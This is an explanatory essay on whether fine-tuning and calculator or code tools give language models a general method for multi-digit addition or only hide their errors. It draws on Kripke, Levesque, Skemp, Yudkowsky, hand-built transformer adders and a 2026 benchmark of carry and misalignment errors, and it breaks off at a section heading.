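# Do fine-tuning and tools make a language model understand arithmetic, or hide its errors?

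## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Language models write fluent essays and computer code, and some have reached medal standard at international mathematics competitions, yet they make mistakes in plain arithmetic. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave leading models of 2024 and 2025 pairs of numbers to add, and every model that worked without running code lost accuracy as the numbers grew longer. Developers repair these mistakes after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text, by training the model further on chosen examples or connecting it to a calculator or a code interpreter. Researchers disagree about whether these repairs give the model a general way of calculating or only remove the errors that someone happened to notice.

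Suppose a model answers 367 + 238 with 505 instead of 605. A developer could train the model on that one sum until it produces 605, train it on a hundred thousand different sums, or leave the model unchanged and attach a calculator. The model will probably then answer 605 in all three cases, but its performance on other sums will differ. Training on the single sum doesn't ensure a correct answer to 468 + 237, which has the same pattern of carries. Training on many sums will probably let the model solve new three-digit problems, but whether it can solve thirty-digit ones is an open question. The calculator can add thirty-digit numbers if the model sends it the right ones, but without the calculator the model will still answer 505 to the original sum.

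### One sum, column by column

The school method starts at the right. In the units column, 7 + 8 = 15, so we write 5 and carry 1. In the tens column, 6 + 3 plus the carried 1 makes 10, so we write 0 and carry 1 again. In the hundreds column, 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, so the result is 605. The general rule works for numbers of any length. If a column has the digits *a* and *b* and receives a carry *c* of 0 or 1, its total is *s* = *a* + *b* + *c*. We write the last digit of *s* and carry 1 to the next column if *s* is 10 or more, and 0 otherwise.

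The wrong answer 505 results from dropping the carry out of the tens column. Bie and colleagues call this a close carry error. The column's total is 9 or 10, so being off by one is enough to add an unneeded carry or drop a necessary one. The digits in the tens column sum to 9, so the column produces a carry only if it receives one from the units. In 4999 + 1, both the tens and hundreds columns depend on the units in this way, and the carry changes every digit of the number.

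### How a model reads and writes numbers

A program called a tokenizer first cuts text into tokens, the units that a language model processes and produces. Bie and colleagues report that GPT-5's tokenizer cuts a run of digits into threes from the left, while Gemini 2.5 appears to make each digit its own token. For GPT-5, 367 is one token, but 1367 becomes 136 followed by 7. If the other number is 238, the 7 that belongs above the 8 is in a token of its own, and the network has to work out the alignment that a pupil gets from squared paper.

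The network then makes a forward pass, running the input through a fixed number of layers to produce a probability for each possible next token. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The model writes the highest digit of an answer first, although carries move from the lowest digit up. A model that writes 605 digit by digit must produce the 6 before it has written anything about the units. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) reports a sign of this in training, where prediction error fell more slowly for the higher digits.

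A chain of thought eases the problem. The model writes intermediate steps, which can start with the units, and each step becomes input for later passes. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, cite theoretical results that transformers, the type of network behind these models, cannot solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass, and that written steps extend what they can compute. But Bie and colleagues place basic arithmetic among the tasks that modern architectures can in principle solve exactly, so a model's failure to add needs an explanation other than the network's design.

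### What each repair alters

Fine-tuning is further training of a model on a chosen set of examples. It changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how the network turns input into output. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies answers or worked solutions, and training adjusts the weights to make this text more probable. The training objective does not specify how the network should arrive at the text. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. If the reward depends only on the final number, faulty working that happens to end in the correct answer, 605, gets the same reward as correct working.

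A tool call needs no change to the weights, although developers often train models to make such calls. The model writes a request for an outside program to add 367 and 238, the program computes 605, and the result goes back into the text. The model still has to call the tool when a calculation is needed, copy the numbers correctly and copy the result into its answer.

Even training that changes the weights may change some things much more than others. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested one open model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, on sums of two, four and six digits after each of three training stages: supervised training, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning. Using probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a quantity from a network's internal activity, Dalton could recover the carries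 about equally well after the supervised and reinforcement stages. The written working did change. When Dalton gave each version's working to the others, all three versions answered more accurately from the working of the final, reinforcement-trained version. The readable carries are weak evidence of how the model adds, because altering the carry inside the network did not reliably produce the answer that the altered carry should give.

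### Four ways to arrive at 605

A correct answer can come from several kinds of process, and they differ in how far they reach.

| Way of computing | On 367 + 238 | On an unseen sum of similar length | On a much longer sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised answer | Returns a stored 605 | No help | No help |
| Heuristic | Fixes the last digit as 5, or the size as roughly 610 | Narrows the answer | Narrows the answer at best |
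| Range-limited method | Computes 605 | Right | Fails outside the trained range |
| General procedure | Computes 605 | Right | Right, given enough time and memory |

Combined heuristics are more powerful than they look. Suppose two numbers end in 7 and 8, and rounding each to the nearest ten gives a total of 610. Their sum must end in 5, because 7 + 8 does, and it must lie within ten of 610. These two facts narrow the answer to 605 or 615 without any carrying.

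Memorizing every answer quickly becomes impractical as numbers get longer. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* counts 10 billion distinct questions for five-digit addition. The computer scientist Hector Levesque based his Summation Room, a thought experiment about adding from a book, on the same kind of rapid growth. A model trained on a million of those 10 billion sums has seen one in ten thousand. If it then answers the rest correctly, it is computing something. But its method may work for five digits and fail for six, so success on unseen problems does not show that the method is general.

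Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, connect this gap to an argument by the philosopher Saul Kripke. In Kripke's example, someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 is asked for 68 + 57. The natural answer is 125, but the person's past sums fit another operation equally well, which Kripke called "quus". It gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. The past answers cannot show which operation the person was following. Barman and colleagues see a counterpart in models trained on sums up to a certain length, whose accuracy is close to perfect within that range and collapses beyond it.

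If Kripke's argument is taken strictly, no finite test is conclusive, for people or for models, because success at thirty digits doesn't guarantee success at thirty-one. Longer tests are still worth running because each one rules out methods that work only on shorter numbers.

The four ways of computing can also occur together. *Looking into the Calculating Mind*, a review of eye-tracking studies, describes people of all ages mixing recall, counting and reworking a problem into an easier one. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, conclude from studies of networks' internals that heuristics persist alongside more general mechanisms. A given model may therefore add in more than one way.

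### Three senses of "understand"

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "understand". To say that a model understands arithmetic may mean that it reliably gives right answers, that it can use a general procedure that works for numbers of any length, or that it grasps why the procedure works. In the last sense, it would grasp, for instance, that a carried 1 stands for ten of the units in the column it came from.

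The demand for reasons has a long history in mathematics teaching. Skemp (1976), in *Relational Understanding and Instrumental Understanding*, distinguished relational understanding, "knowing both what to do and why", from instrumental understanding, or "rules without reasons". One boy Skemp tried to help had learnt to multiply decimals by dropping the points, multiplying the whole numbers and putting back the total number of decimal places. He used the same rule for division and got 0.08 for 4.8 ÷ 0.6 instead of 8. He had followed the rule correctly but had no idea where it applied.

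Skemp preferred relational understanding but acknowledged that rules without reasons are usually easier to learn and produce a page of right answers sooner, and that mathematicians who know the reasons often work by rule anyway. A pupil can command a general procedure and still have only instrumental understanding, for example by adding numbers of any length in columns without knowing what the carried 1 stands for. Beckmann and Queloz use a different standard. They speak of "principled understanding" when a network stops relying on memorised facts and forms a compact circuit, a small part of the network that connects those facts. That is close to command of a procedure, whereas Skemp's relational understanding also requires knowing why the procedure works.

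Skemp also saw why the matter is hard to settle from outside. A visitor who has memorised a few routes through a town and one who has a mental map of it look the same walking from A to B, until one of them takes a wrong turn. Written work reveals little about how a pupil produced it, so Skemp recommended talking with the pupil. This works poorly with a language model. The blog post *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* points out that a chain of thought is also output and may not reflect the process that led to the answer.

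### Competence and performance

Neither right nor wrong answers prove whether a model has a method. Linguists and psychologists, following Noam Chomsky, distinguish competence from performance. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, describes competence as a system's underlying knowledge and performance as the use of that knowledge under limits such as memory and attention. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" can still conjugate the verb. Other failures do show missing knowledge, as when someone who speaks only English fails to follow a sentence in Mandarin. To avoid presupposing a mind, Millière and Rathkopf adapt the terms, defining performance as how closely behaviour meets a standard of success and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

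People who can add still make mistakes, and they make more when they have to carry. *No developmental fronto-parietal shift in brain activation during mental arithmetic* cites experiments in which carrying raised error rates and response times in children, adolescents, and younger and older adults, an effect that researchers attribute to the load on working memory. Someone who knows the column method perfectly but errs independently on one column in a hundred will get about 60 per cent of fifty-column sums right, and only about 37 per cent of hundred-column sums. This person would look like a poor adder under exact-match scoring, which accepts an answer only if every digit is correct.

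The pattern of errors is often more informative than their number. Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, drew on thousands of pupils' subtraction tests to distinguish slips, which are unintended, from "bugs", which are faulty procedures that a pupil follows consistently. If a pupil has the bug of always borrowing, even the digits of the wrong answers are predictable. Practice and care may reduce slips, but correcting a bug requires changing the procedure.

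This line is harder to draw for a model. Barman and colleagues expect a system that has learnt the rule for addition to decline gradually as it runs short of memory or numerical precision, and they read a sudden collapse as a sign that it never learnt the rule. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, explain failures on long repetitive tasks differently. They argue that small inaccuracies in attention, the mechanism that picks out relevant earlier tokens, accumulate until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. Their formula predicts accuracy near 100 per cent on short tasks and a fall as tasks get longer, and it fitted most of their tests on eight kinds of task. A plateau followed by a drop is therefore weak evidence of a missing method. A drop exactly at the longest length used in training is stronger evidence, because accumulating noise would not explain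 why accuracy falls at that particular point.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) rightly notes that a single failure does not disprove a capacity, but a defender could use the same argument to excuse any number of failures. Millière and Rathkopf propose that a failure is no evidence against competence if its cause lies outside the parts and operations that explain the system's successes. An answer that the grader rejects for its format clearly meets this condition, but a dropped carry does not, because carrying is part of adding. For dropped carries, we still have to ask Brown and VanLehn's question of whether the error follows a rule or happens now and then.

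### Four views of the repairs

One view is that fixing a model's errors hides its lack of competence. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated this with a parable about people who build an adding machine by entering one sum after another. Bie and colleagues share some of this worry. They think tools or targeted training could probably fix the arithmetic errors they found, but doubt that correcting weaknesses one by one leads to reliable general-purpose systems.

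A more hopeful view is that some training teaches the model a real method. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) argues that repeated exposure to worked solutions leads even a small model to internalise the structure of a procedure, and reports tests on similar problems that were not in the training data. However, a model could also succeed on similar problems with a method that works only within a limited range.

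Others would judge the model and its tool together, as they would an accountant with a spreadsheet. Raju and Netrapalli say that the long calculations they study have no direct practical interest, because models can easily write code to do them.

The last view is that reliability is all that matters. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* notes that manufacturers test chips and teachers examine children without refuting Kripke, and that the resulting operational guarantee "seems to be all we want in practice". According to the post, however, exam scores alone may not provide this guarantee, since perfect marks on four-digit multiplication are weak evidence of accuracy on longer numbers.

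Experiments can help distinguish masking from installing, at least for a particular model and kind of training. Whether to count the calculator as part of the system being tested depends on the purpose of the test. A firm that wants correct invoices can reasonably include it, but a researcher who wants to know what training did to the weights has to remove it.

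## Lookup tables, rules and understanding

Long before language models existed, people argued about whether a machine could really add. They mostly used thought experiments in which a machine or a person gives correct sums without having any method. Some of these arguments still work well when applied to current models, and others need revising.

### A calculator filled by hand

In *Artificial Addition*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a world in which people add sheep by instinct, without knowing how. Their pocket calculators contain a giant table of sums that experts have typed in, such as "Plus-Of(Seven, Six) = Thirteen". The table only covers starting numbers between zero and one hundred, so anyone who enters two hundred plus two hundred gets an error message. The experts expect to need at least a century to build a calculator that adds as well as a twelve-year-old.

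Some people in the parable want to store more facts, hoping that real addition will appear once there are enough of them. Others want a machine that learns how numbers relate by observing apples, as children do, or one that understands ordinary language and can learn sums by "exploring the Web". Others would imitate evolution, scan a human brain or wait for faster computers. Nobody tries to find out what addition is. A real processor can add large numbers because it treats each one as an ordered structure of 32 bits rather than an opaque label.

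Yudkowsky compares the imaginary calculators to tape recorders because they play back knowledge that somebody else generated and don't contain the process that generated it. Typing in another thousand sums would let them answer those sums but no others. He uses addition as an analogy for intelligence, to criticize artificial intelligence research that tries to get around a missing insight instead of looking for it.

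*Truly Part Of You*, which Yudkowsky published the next day, tests this kind of borrowed knowledge by asking whether you could regenerate it if someone deleted it from your mind. The hand-filled calculator fails because, once its entry for seven plus six is gone, a human has to type it in again. Similarly, a person who has only been told that two plus four is six still has to be told what two plus five is.

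The test gets stricter as more is deleted. Yudkowsky expects he could re-prove Pythagoras' theorem after losing every proof of it, but is less sure he would notice there was a theorem to prove if he forgot the theorem too. Similarly, a pupil who forgets the answer to 367 + 238 can get it back with the column method. If the pupil forgets the method as well, knowing that the digits stand for hundreds, tens and units may be enough to work it out again. A pupil who has only what Skemp calls rules without reasons can recover the answer but not the method.

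Researchers cannot easily delete one sum from a language model, but they can do something similar by asking for a sum that was never in its training data. If the model answers correctly, it must have generated the answer. Part of the parable is now dated. *The world where LLMs are possible*, a 2023 reply to *Artificial Addition*, points out that language models came to work in roughly one of the ways Yudkowsky mocked, by learning a vast network of relations from text on the Web. The reply also explains why the idea looked hopeless. Getting from a collection of facts to the rule they fit takes induction, which the builders would have to supply. Since the builders could already do induction, it seemed easier for them to find the rule and install it directly.

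Models trained on text do solve sums that nobody typed in. In a small pilot reported in *Don't Train It, Write It* (Rivadeneira Quintero, 2026), the open model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct wrote out its steps and got 3 of 20 fifteen-digit sums right. There are about 10³⁰ such sums, so it cannot have looked these up. At twenty digits it got none right, and 19 of the 20 attempts ran out of space before reaching an answer. This model is not a "tape recorder", though few people would say that it can add fifteen-digit numbers. Yudkowsky's warning still holds in part, because builders who do not know how their machine adds cannot say in advance where it will stop working.

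### The Summation Room

The calculators in the parable hold about ten thousand sums. In *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), the computer scientist Hector Levesque asked what happens when the table has to be much larger. Levesque was replying to an argument by the philosopher John Searle. *The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes it. An English speaker who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of instructions. By following the book, the person answers written Chinese messages so well that people outside believe a Chinese speaker is replying. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Critics answered that the whole system of person and book understands Chinese, even if the person does not. Searle replied that if the person memorised the book and left the room, there would be no larger system, and the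 person would still understand no Chinese.

Levesque objects that Searle's argument depends on what the book contains. Some books would teach the reader Chinese, and Searle needs one that a person could memorise without learning the language. Since nobody knows what a complete book for Chinese would contain, Levesque turns to addition, a task everyone can analyse. In his Summation Room, a person who does not know how to add receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and has to send back the total of each list.

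Book A has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The person turns to the chapter given by the first number, then the section given by the second, and continues to the end of the list, where the total is printed. Levesque agrees with Searle that this is not adding, even if the person has memorised the book. But Book A would need (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ entries, and Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10¹⁰⁰, though the usual estimate is nearer 10⁸⁰. A partial copy would be useless, because even one with 10²⁰ of the answers would have only a 1 in 10¹⁸⁰ chance of containing a randomly chosen list.

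Book B is a pamphlet with a ten-by-ten table that gives the sum of any two digits, from 00 to 18, and four short procedures that use the table. Levesque wrote the procedures for adding twenty numbers, but they work the same way for two.

| Procedure | What the person does | Units column of 367 + 238 |
|---|---|---|
| PROC1 | Looks up two digits in the table | 7 and 8 give 15 |
| PROC2 | Adds one digit to a three-digit running total, using PROC1 three times | 8 added to 007 gives 015 |
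| PROC3 | Repeats PROC2 for each digit in the column | 000, then 007, then 015 |
| PROC4 | Writes the last digit of the total and starts the next column from the rest | Writes 5, starts the tens from 001 |

In the tens column the running total goes from 001 to 007 to 010, so the person writes 0 and starts the hundreds column from 001. Adding 3 and 2 gives 006, and the answer is 605. The running total never needs more than three digits, because a column of twenty nines adds up to 180 and the carry is at most 19, for a maximum of 199.

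Levesque claims that anyone who memorises Book B has learned to add, though the person may not realise it or even know that the symbols are numbers. This is a large concession to Searle. The person understands addition if understanding means command of a procedure, but Levesque has not shown that the person has gained any understanding in the sense of knowing what the symbols stand for.

For Levesque, how much the person has memorised does not affect whether they are adding. Book D is like Book B but works on two digits at a time from a 100 × 100 table, which amounts to adding in base 100. Book C relies on a device that stores the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers, about 10²⁰ of them, which Levesque thought was at the limit of what people could build. Using the device repeatedly to sum twenty numbers still counts as adding, in base ten billion. By the same reasoning, a language model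 with three-digit tokens could add in base 1000 by storing the million sums of two tokens and handling the carries between them.

Levesque's verdict changes if the task is only to add two ten-digit numbers and the person does it with a single lookup in the device. That step doesn't suggest how to add a longer list. Book B, read literally, is also limited, to lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. Levesque says we extend a "courtesy" to its user because we can see that one more page would adapt it to lists of any size. When we say that someone can add, we usually mean this general ability.

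Book B consists of readable steps, so we can see how to extend it. It is harder to justify assuming that a neural network can be extended in the same way. Nobody can tell from its weights whether a network that adds ten-digit numbers needs only a small extension to add thirty-digit ones, so someone has to test it. Levesque also assumes that every answer is right, and argues that without a table the only option is to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and combine the results. A set of heuristics also takes numbers apart, but gets some sums wrong. The argument can therefore show that a model is not using a table of whole answers, but not that it is using anything like Book B.

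#### Pencil, paper and calculators

Levesque allows the person in the room to use as much pencil and paper as necessary, but not to phone a friend or use a calculator. Paper only stores what the person writes on it, whereas a friend or a calculator would do the adding. If the person could use either, a correct total would not be evidence that the person can add. Levesque's later definition of adding requires that the procedure "uses no other source of information".

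A language model's chain of thought corresponds to the paper, and its code interpreter to the calculator. But the boundary between the two is not entirely clear. Levesque accepts the device in Book C because it only stores sums, although a person pressing its buttons could not tell it from a ten-digit calculator. His rule therefore depends on how the device works inside, which is awkward because he concludes by agreeing with Alan Turing that behaviour is what matters. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who hold that a tool can be part of a person's mind, would also dispute where Levesque draws the line.

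#### What Levesque answers and what is left

The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that a table could pass any conversational test of limited length. There would be finitely many possible conversations, so a large enough table could hold a sensible reply for each. Levesque replies that such a table can be too large to exist. Twenty ten-digit numbers fit on one page, but no table that could exist would have an entry for every such list.

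This is a good answer to anyone who suspects that a real machine works by lookup. It doesn't refute Block's conceptual point, because a table that is impossible to build would still behave intelligently without being intelligent, and Levesque says much the same about Book A. Against Searle, Levesque argues that if nobody can fake twelve-digit replies to a single message about sums, Searle has to explain why unlimited conversation in Chinese would be easier to fake.

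### Counting the sums

Levesque's count works for numbers of any length. There are 10ⁿ *n*-digit numbers if we allow leading zeros, because each of the *n* places can hold any of ten digits. Each number can be added to any of the 10ⁿ, which makes 10ⁿ × 10ⁿ = 10²ⁿ sums. Forbidding leading zeros reduces this by about a fifth, and treating 367 + 238 and 238 + 367 as one problem nearly halves it, but every extra digit still multiplies the number of sums by about a hundred.

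Suppose a language model trained on ten trillion tokens of text that contained nothing but different sums, at ten tokens each. It would have seen 10¹² sums, far more than real training text contains. The table shows what share of the possible sums of each length they could cover if they were all of that length.

| Digits in each number | Possible pairs | Share that 10¹² stored sums could cover |
|---|---|---|
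| 3 | 10⁶ | All |
| 6 | 10¹² | All |
| 8 | 10¹⁶ | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 1 in 100 million |
| 15 | 10³⁰ | 1 in 10¹⁸ |

If a tester draws a thousand ten-digit sums at random, the expected number that the model has seen in training is 0.00001, so a model that gets most of them right is not remembering whole answers. With three-digit sums, the number of correct answers can't show whether the model is remembering them, however many questions the tester asks, unless the tester knows which sums were in the training data.

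The random draw is essential because people do not write down numbers at random. A model may well have seen 5,000,000,000 + 5,000,000,000, even though both numbers have ten digits. If a test uses round numbers, prices or textbook exercises, the model is much more likely to be able to answer from memory than the table suggests.

The count also applies only to whole answers. A column has a hundred possible pairs of digits, or two hundred cases if we include whether a carry comes in, and a network can easily store all of them. Storing them is not a flaw, since Book B also depends on a memorised table of the same hundred pairs. The count doesn't show how the network uses what it has stored.

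### Plus, quus and the next sum

Someone who clearly isn't using a table may still be following a different rule from the one we suppose. Kripke used the example of "quus", an operation that matches addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5, to press this point about people. He published it in 1982 as a reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, did not personally endorse the sceptic's argument.

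The sceptic accepts that 68 and 57 make 125. *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separates this arithmetic from the question of what "plus" meant. If the person meant addition when they used the word in the past, the right answer now is 125, but if they meant quus, it is 5. The sceptic grants the person perfect memory and faultless calculation, and asks what fact about them makes it the case that they meant addition. Their past sums can't settle this, because they fit both operations. Citing the column method doesn't help either, because the person has only ever carried in small sums, and the sceptic can ask what they meant by "carry".

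#### Dispositions

One reply is that a person means addition if they are disposed to answer with the sum. Dispositions go beyond the record of past answers because they cover questions that nobody has asked yet. *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a problem with this reply. People are finite, so no one is disposed to add numbers too long to take in during a lifetime, and the sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from addition only for those numbers.

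The other difficulty is accounting for errors. Smith always forgets to carry and answers 28 to 19 + 19. We want to call this wrong, but if dispositions fix what Smith means, then Smith means a different operation, addition without carrying, and performs it perfectly. A model that reliably drops carries can likewise be described as adding wrongly or as correctly performing a different operation.

Philosophers have tried to repair the reply. Simon Blackburn argued that a glass is fragile even in places it will never reach, such as Alpha Centauri, and that someone might likewise be disposed to go on adding beyond any number they will actually meet. Paul Boghossian objected that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri and still be the same glass, whereas adding enormous numbers might take a brain the size of the universe. Jared Warren proposed counting only answers given in normal, clear-headed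 conditions, provided that the share of errors shrinks towards zero as the person answers more questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that "normal" would have to exclude cases in which the person means some other function and makes mistakes, and that it is hard to see how to exclude them without assuming that the person means addition.

#### Simplicity

A natural objection is that addition does the same thing for all numbers, however large, while quus has an added special case. The philosopher David Lewis defended this reply, writing that quadding, or following quus, "is worse by a disjunction". Kripke objected to this appeal to simplicity, arguing that people know what they mean without any inference and do not find it out by comparing theories of their own past behaviour.

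That objection is much weaker when the question is what a machine is doing, because an outside observer has to infer the answer anyway, and scientists ordinarily prefer simpler explanations. But a rule that is simple for us may be hard for the network. *Mind The Gap* (2025) argues that neural networks learn shallow, parallel algorithms more easily than deep, sequential ones. The school method is sequential, since the result in each column may depend on a carry from the one before. Training may therefore produce a method that looks complicated on paper but is easier for the network to learn.

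#### Shared practice

In Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein gives up looking for a fact about an individual that settles what that person means by a word. We say that Jones means addition by "plus" if Jones's answers agree with the community's often enough, especially in simple cases, and if the wrong ones look like slips in the usual procedure. Answering 5 to 68 + 57 does not look like a slip. Such judgments are useful because they help people decide whom to rely on, as when a customer who wants five apples chooses a grocer.

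Barman and colleagues argue that this answer suits people better than models. Other speakers keep correcting a person, but a model taking a test is checked only against a benchmark, which they describe as a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases. The contrast is a little overdrawn, since users complain about wrong answers and developers retrain models in response. Their stronger point is that shared practice settles which answer is correct but does not show what capacity produced it.

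#### Machines and people

Kripke's sceptical argument applies to people as much as to machines. He considered the idea that a person contains a machine whose operations embody addition, and rejected it along with the other candidate facts. An actual machine is also finite, and whether an odd output counts as a malfunction depends on what someone intended the machine to compute.

In practice, quus is only a philosopher's invention when applied to people, because nobody has met a person who adds normally up to 56 and then starts answering 5. For a model, a rule that works up to some length and then fails is a serious hypothesis, because Barman and colleagues found that accuracy fell suddenly beyond the training range. Researchers can also examine a model more thoroughly than a person, since they can test it on a million sums and read every one of its weights.

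### Adders built by hand

Barman and colleagues grant that a transformer can in principle run any computable procedure if someone programs it to, but deny that this shows it can learn the procedure. Tiny transformers that programmers have built to do addition illustrate both points. The machine learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos runs a public contest to find the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99 per cent accuracy. The test consists of 10,000 random sums and ten edge cases, including the longest chains of carries. The surrounding code must be generic, so the network itself has to align the digits and handle the carries.

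Contestants may set the weights by hand or train them. By April 2026, the smallest hand-built entry had ten parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and answered every test sum correctly. In October, *Infinity Machine* (2026) reported that an AI agent had designed a five-parameter adder in eight minutes for $1.05. The adder got all 10,010 sums right. These parameter counts slightly understate the size of the designs, because the contest does not count fixed encodings of position.

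Levesque would not have accepted correct ten-digit sums as proof that a system was adding, because a table of 10²⁰ answers seemed just about possible to build. But ten parameters cannot store that many answers, so these networks must be calculating them.

Networks that can add do not necessarily calculate as we do. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* describes a hand-built design with 36 parameters that never carries digits in the way taught at school. It uses a form of attention whose strength falls tenfold with each position, which supplies the powers of ten. The network multiplies each digit by its power of ten and sums the results into a single internal number. It then writes the answer from the left, subtracting the value of the digits already written and choosing the largest digit at each place that does not exceed what remains. For 367 + 238, the internal total is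 605. The network writes 6, which leaves 5, then writes 0 in the tens place and 5 in the units.

The number format limits the length of the sums this design can handle. An eleven-digit total needs eleven digits of precision, and the common 32-bit format has only about seven, so the programmer used 64-bit numbers, which have about sixteen. The method is correct for ten-digit sums but would fail on thirty-digit ones unless someone changed the format. In the terms of the previous section, it is range-limited, even though the programmer understood addition.

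Papailiopoulos calls a hand-built entry "a constructive proof" that the architecture can represent addition, whether or not training would find the same solution. The builder of the 36-parameter adder doubts that a transformer could feasibly learn that design, partly because its very large internal values would make training unstable. Training can find other designs, and the smallest trained entry in April, with 62 parameters, also answered every test sum correctly. But the contestants trained these networks only on addition and tuned the architecture and training for it, so their success does not show that a general language model learns a similar method from ordinary text or from a few thousand extra examples.

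Rivadeneira Quintero's experiment brings the comparison closer to models that people use. An AI agent wrote addition directly into two small Qwen2.5 models by adding attention heads and neurons, without fitting any weight to the answers of example sums. It made five separate attempts on each model, and all ten versions scored 100 per cent at every length up to thirty digits, although the agent could run the models only on sums of up to twelve digits. For comparison, Rivadeneira Quintero fine-tuned the larger model on 25,600 practice sums with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The fine-tuned model got 91.5 per cent of sums right at lengths up to twelve digits, 13.0 per cent from thirteen to twenty, and none beyond that. This was the best of only four configurations, and a larger training effort might have done better. Still, a transformer of this size can clearly carry out a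 method that works at thirty digits, and the training did not produce one.

The hand-written versions can also fail, according to the agent's own reports, when each of several columns in a row has digits that sum to 9. The number of columns needed ranges from five to eight, depending on the version. In a random sum, one column in ten has digits that sum to 9, so the chance of five in a row at a given place is 1 in 100,000. The final test had 3,000 sums, a hundred at each length from one to thirty digits. By a rough calculation, we should expect only about 0.3 of them to contain a run of five, and practically none to contain a run of eight. Even after 10,000 correct answers in a row on random sums, the true error rate could still be about 3 in 10,000. To find the weakness, a tester has to choose sums like 444,445 + 555,555, in which a carry from the units passes through five columns to give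 1,000,000.

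## Tests of models as released

A company that sells access to a language model usually keeps the model's weights and training data private, so outsiders can only send the model questions and read its answers. They can still learn a good deal about how it adds by choosing the questions well, because stored answers, heuristics and general procedures fail on different sums.

### Four behavioural tests

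| Test | Example | Favours a general procedure | Counts against one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer numbers | Three-digit sums, then thirty-digit sums | Accuracy holds or declines slowly | Accuracy collapses, or rises and falls with length |
| Swapped operands | 367 + 238 and 238 + 367 | The same answer both ways | One order reliably right, the other reliably wrong |
| New symbols | iey + air, with a letter for each digit | Accuracy survives the change | Accuracy collapses |
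| Pattern of errors | 505 instead of 605 | Rare slips of every kind | Errors tied to length, wording or one kind of column |

A model that correctly adds random thirty-digit numbers cannot be looking up the answers, but its success only shows that its method works for numbers of that length. Failure is harder to interpret, because a drop in accuracy is most informative when it occurs at the longest length used in training, and outsiders don't know that length for commercial models.

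The column method gives the same result whichever number comes first. Rounding both numbers before adding them does too, so a model can pass the swapping test with a heuristic. A tester can interpret a failure only by repeating each question, because models usually pick their tokens partly at random and may give different answers to the same sum.

Replacing digits with letters keeps a model from benefiting from similar numerals it has seen before. A model that fails may be unable to add, or it may be able to add but mishandle the notation. Wrong answers are often the most informative evidence because they can suggest different faults. For 367 + 238, an answer of 505 drops a carry, while 3,908 comes from shifting 367 one place to the left and adding 3,670 to 238.

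### A hundred sums at every length

In February 2026, Bie and colleagues published a test of how well models add numbers of different lengths. They drew 100 random pairs of numbers for each length from 1 to 100 digits, 10,000 sums in all. They gave the sums to Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B, and to a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. Newer models have replaced all of these.

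The prompt asked for the sum and told the model to write just the answer. Other wordings did not raise accuracy significantly. The marking was generous, ignoring commas and accepting a reply if any run of digits in it was correct, even if the model then settled on a different number. The results do not show how much hidden working the models did. A reasoning model can work through a sum before it writes "just the answer".

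The accuracy of every model that worked without code fell well below 100 per cent as the numbers grew, and most models already had a noticeable error rate at twenty digits. Larger models were generally more accurate. Some models were more accurate at certain lengths than at shorter ones.

Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution did much better because it usually wrote a short Python script to do the sum. It still made some errors, either because it didn't use the tool or because it miscopied the result.

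### Shifted numbers and borderline carries

Two kinds of mistake account for most of the wrong answers. One is the misalignment error, in which the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted by one or more places. The correct answer to 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched a sum shifted by up to ten places. A random answer would pass this check about 0.002 per cent of the time.

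The other kind is the close carry error, like the dropped carry in 505. To find these, the researchers checked the first wrong digit from the left in each answer. They recorded a close carry error if that digit was one too large and the next column to the right totaled 9, or one too small and that column totaled 10.

Together the two kinds accounted for 87.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's and 92.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The lowest share was 55.6 per cent, for Gemma 3 27B. Claude Opus 4.1 mostly got close carries wrong, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers. Some models also produced runaway answers, which were at least 50 per cent longer than the correct one and occasionally thousands of digits long.

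#### GPT-5's three-digit rhythm

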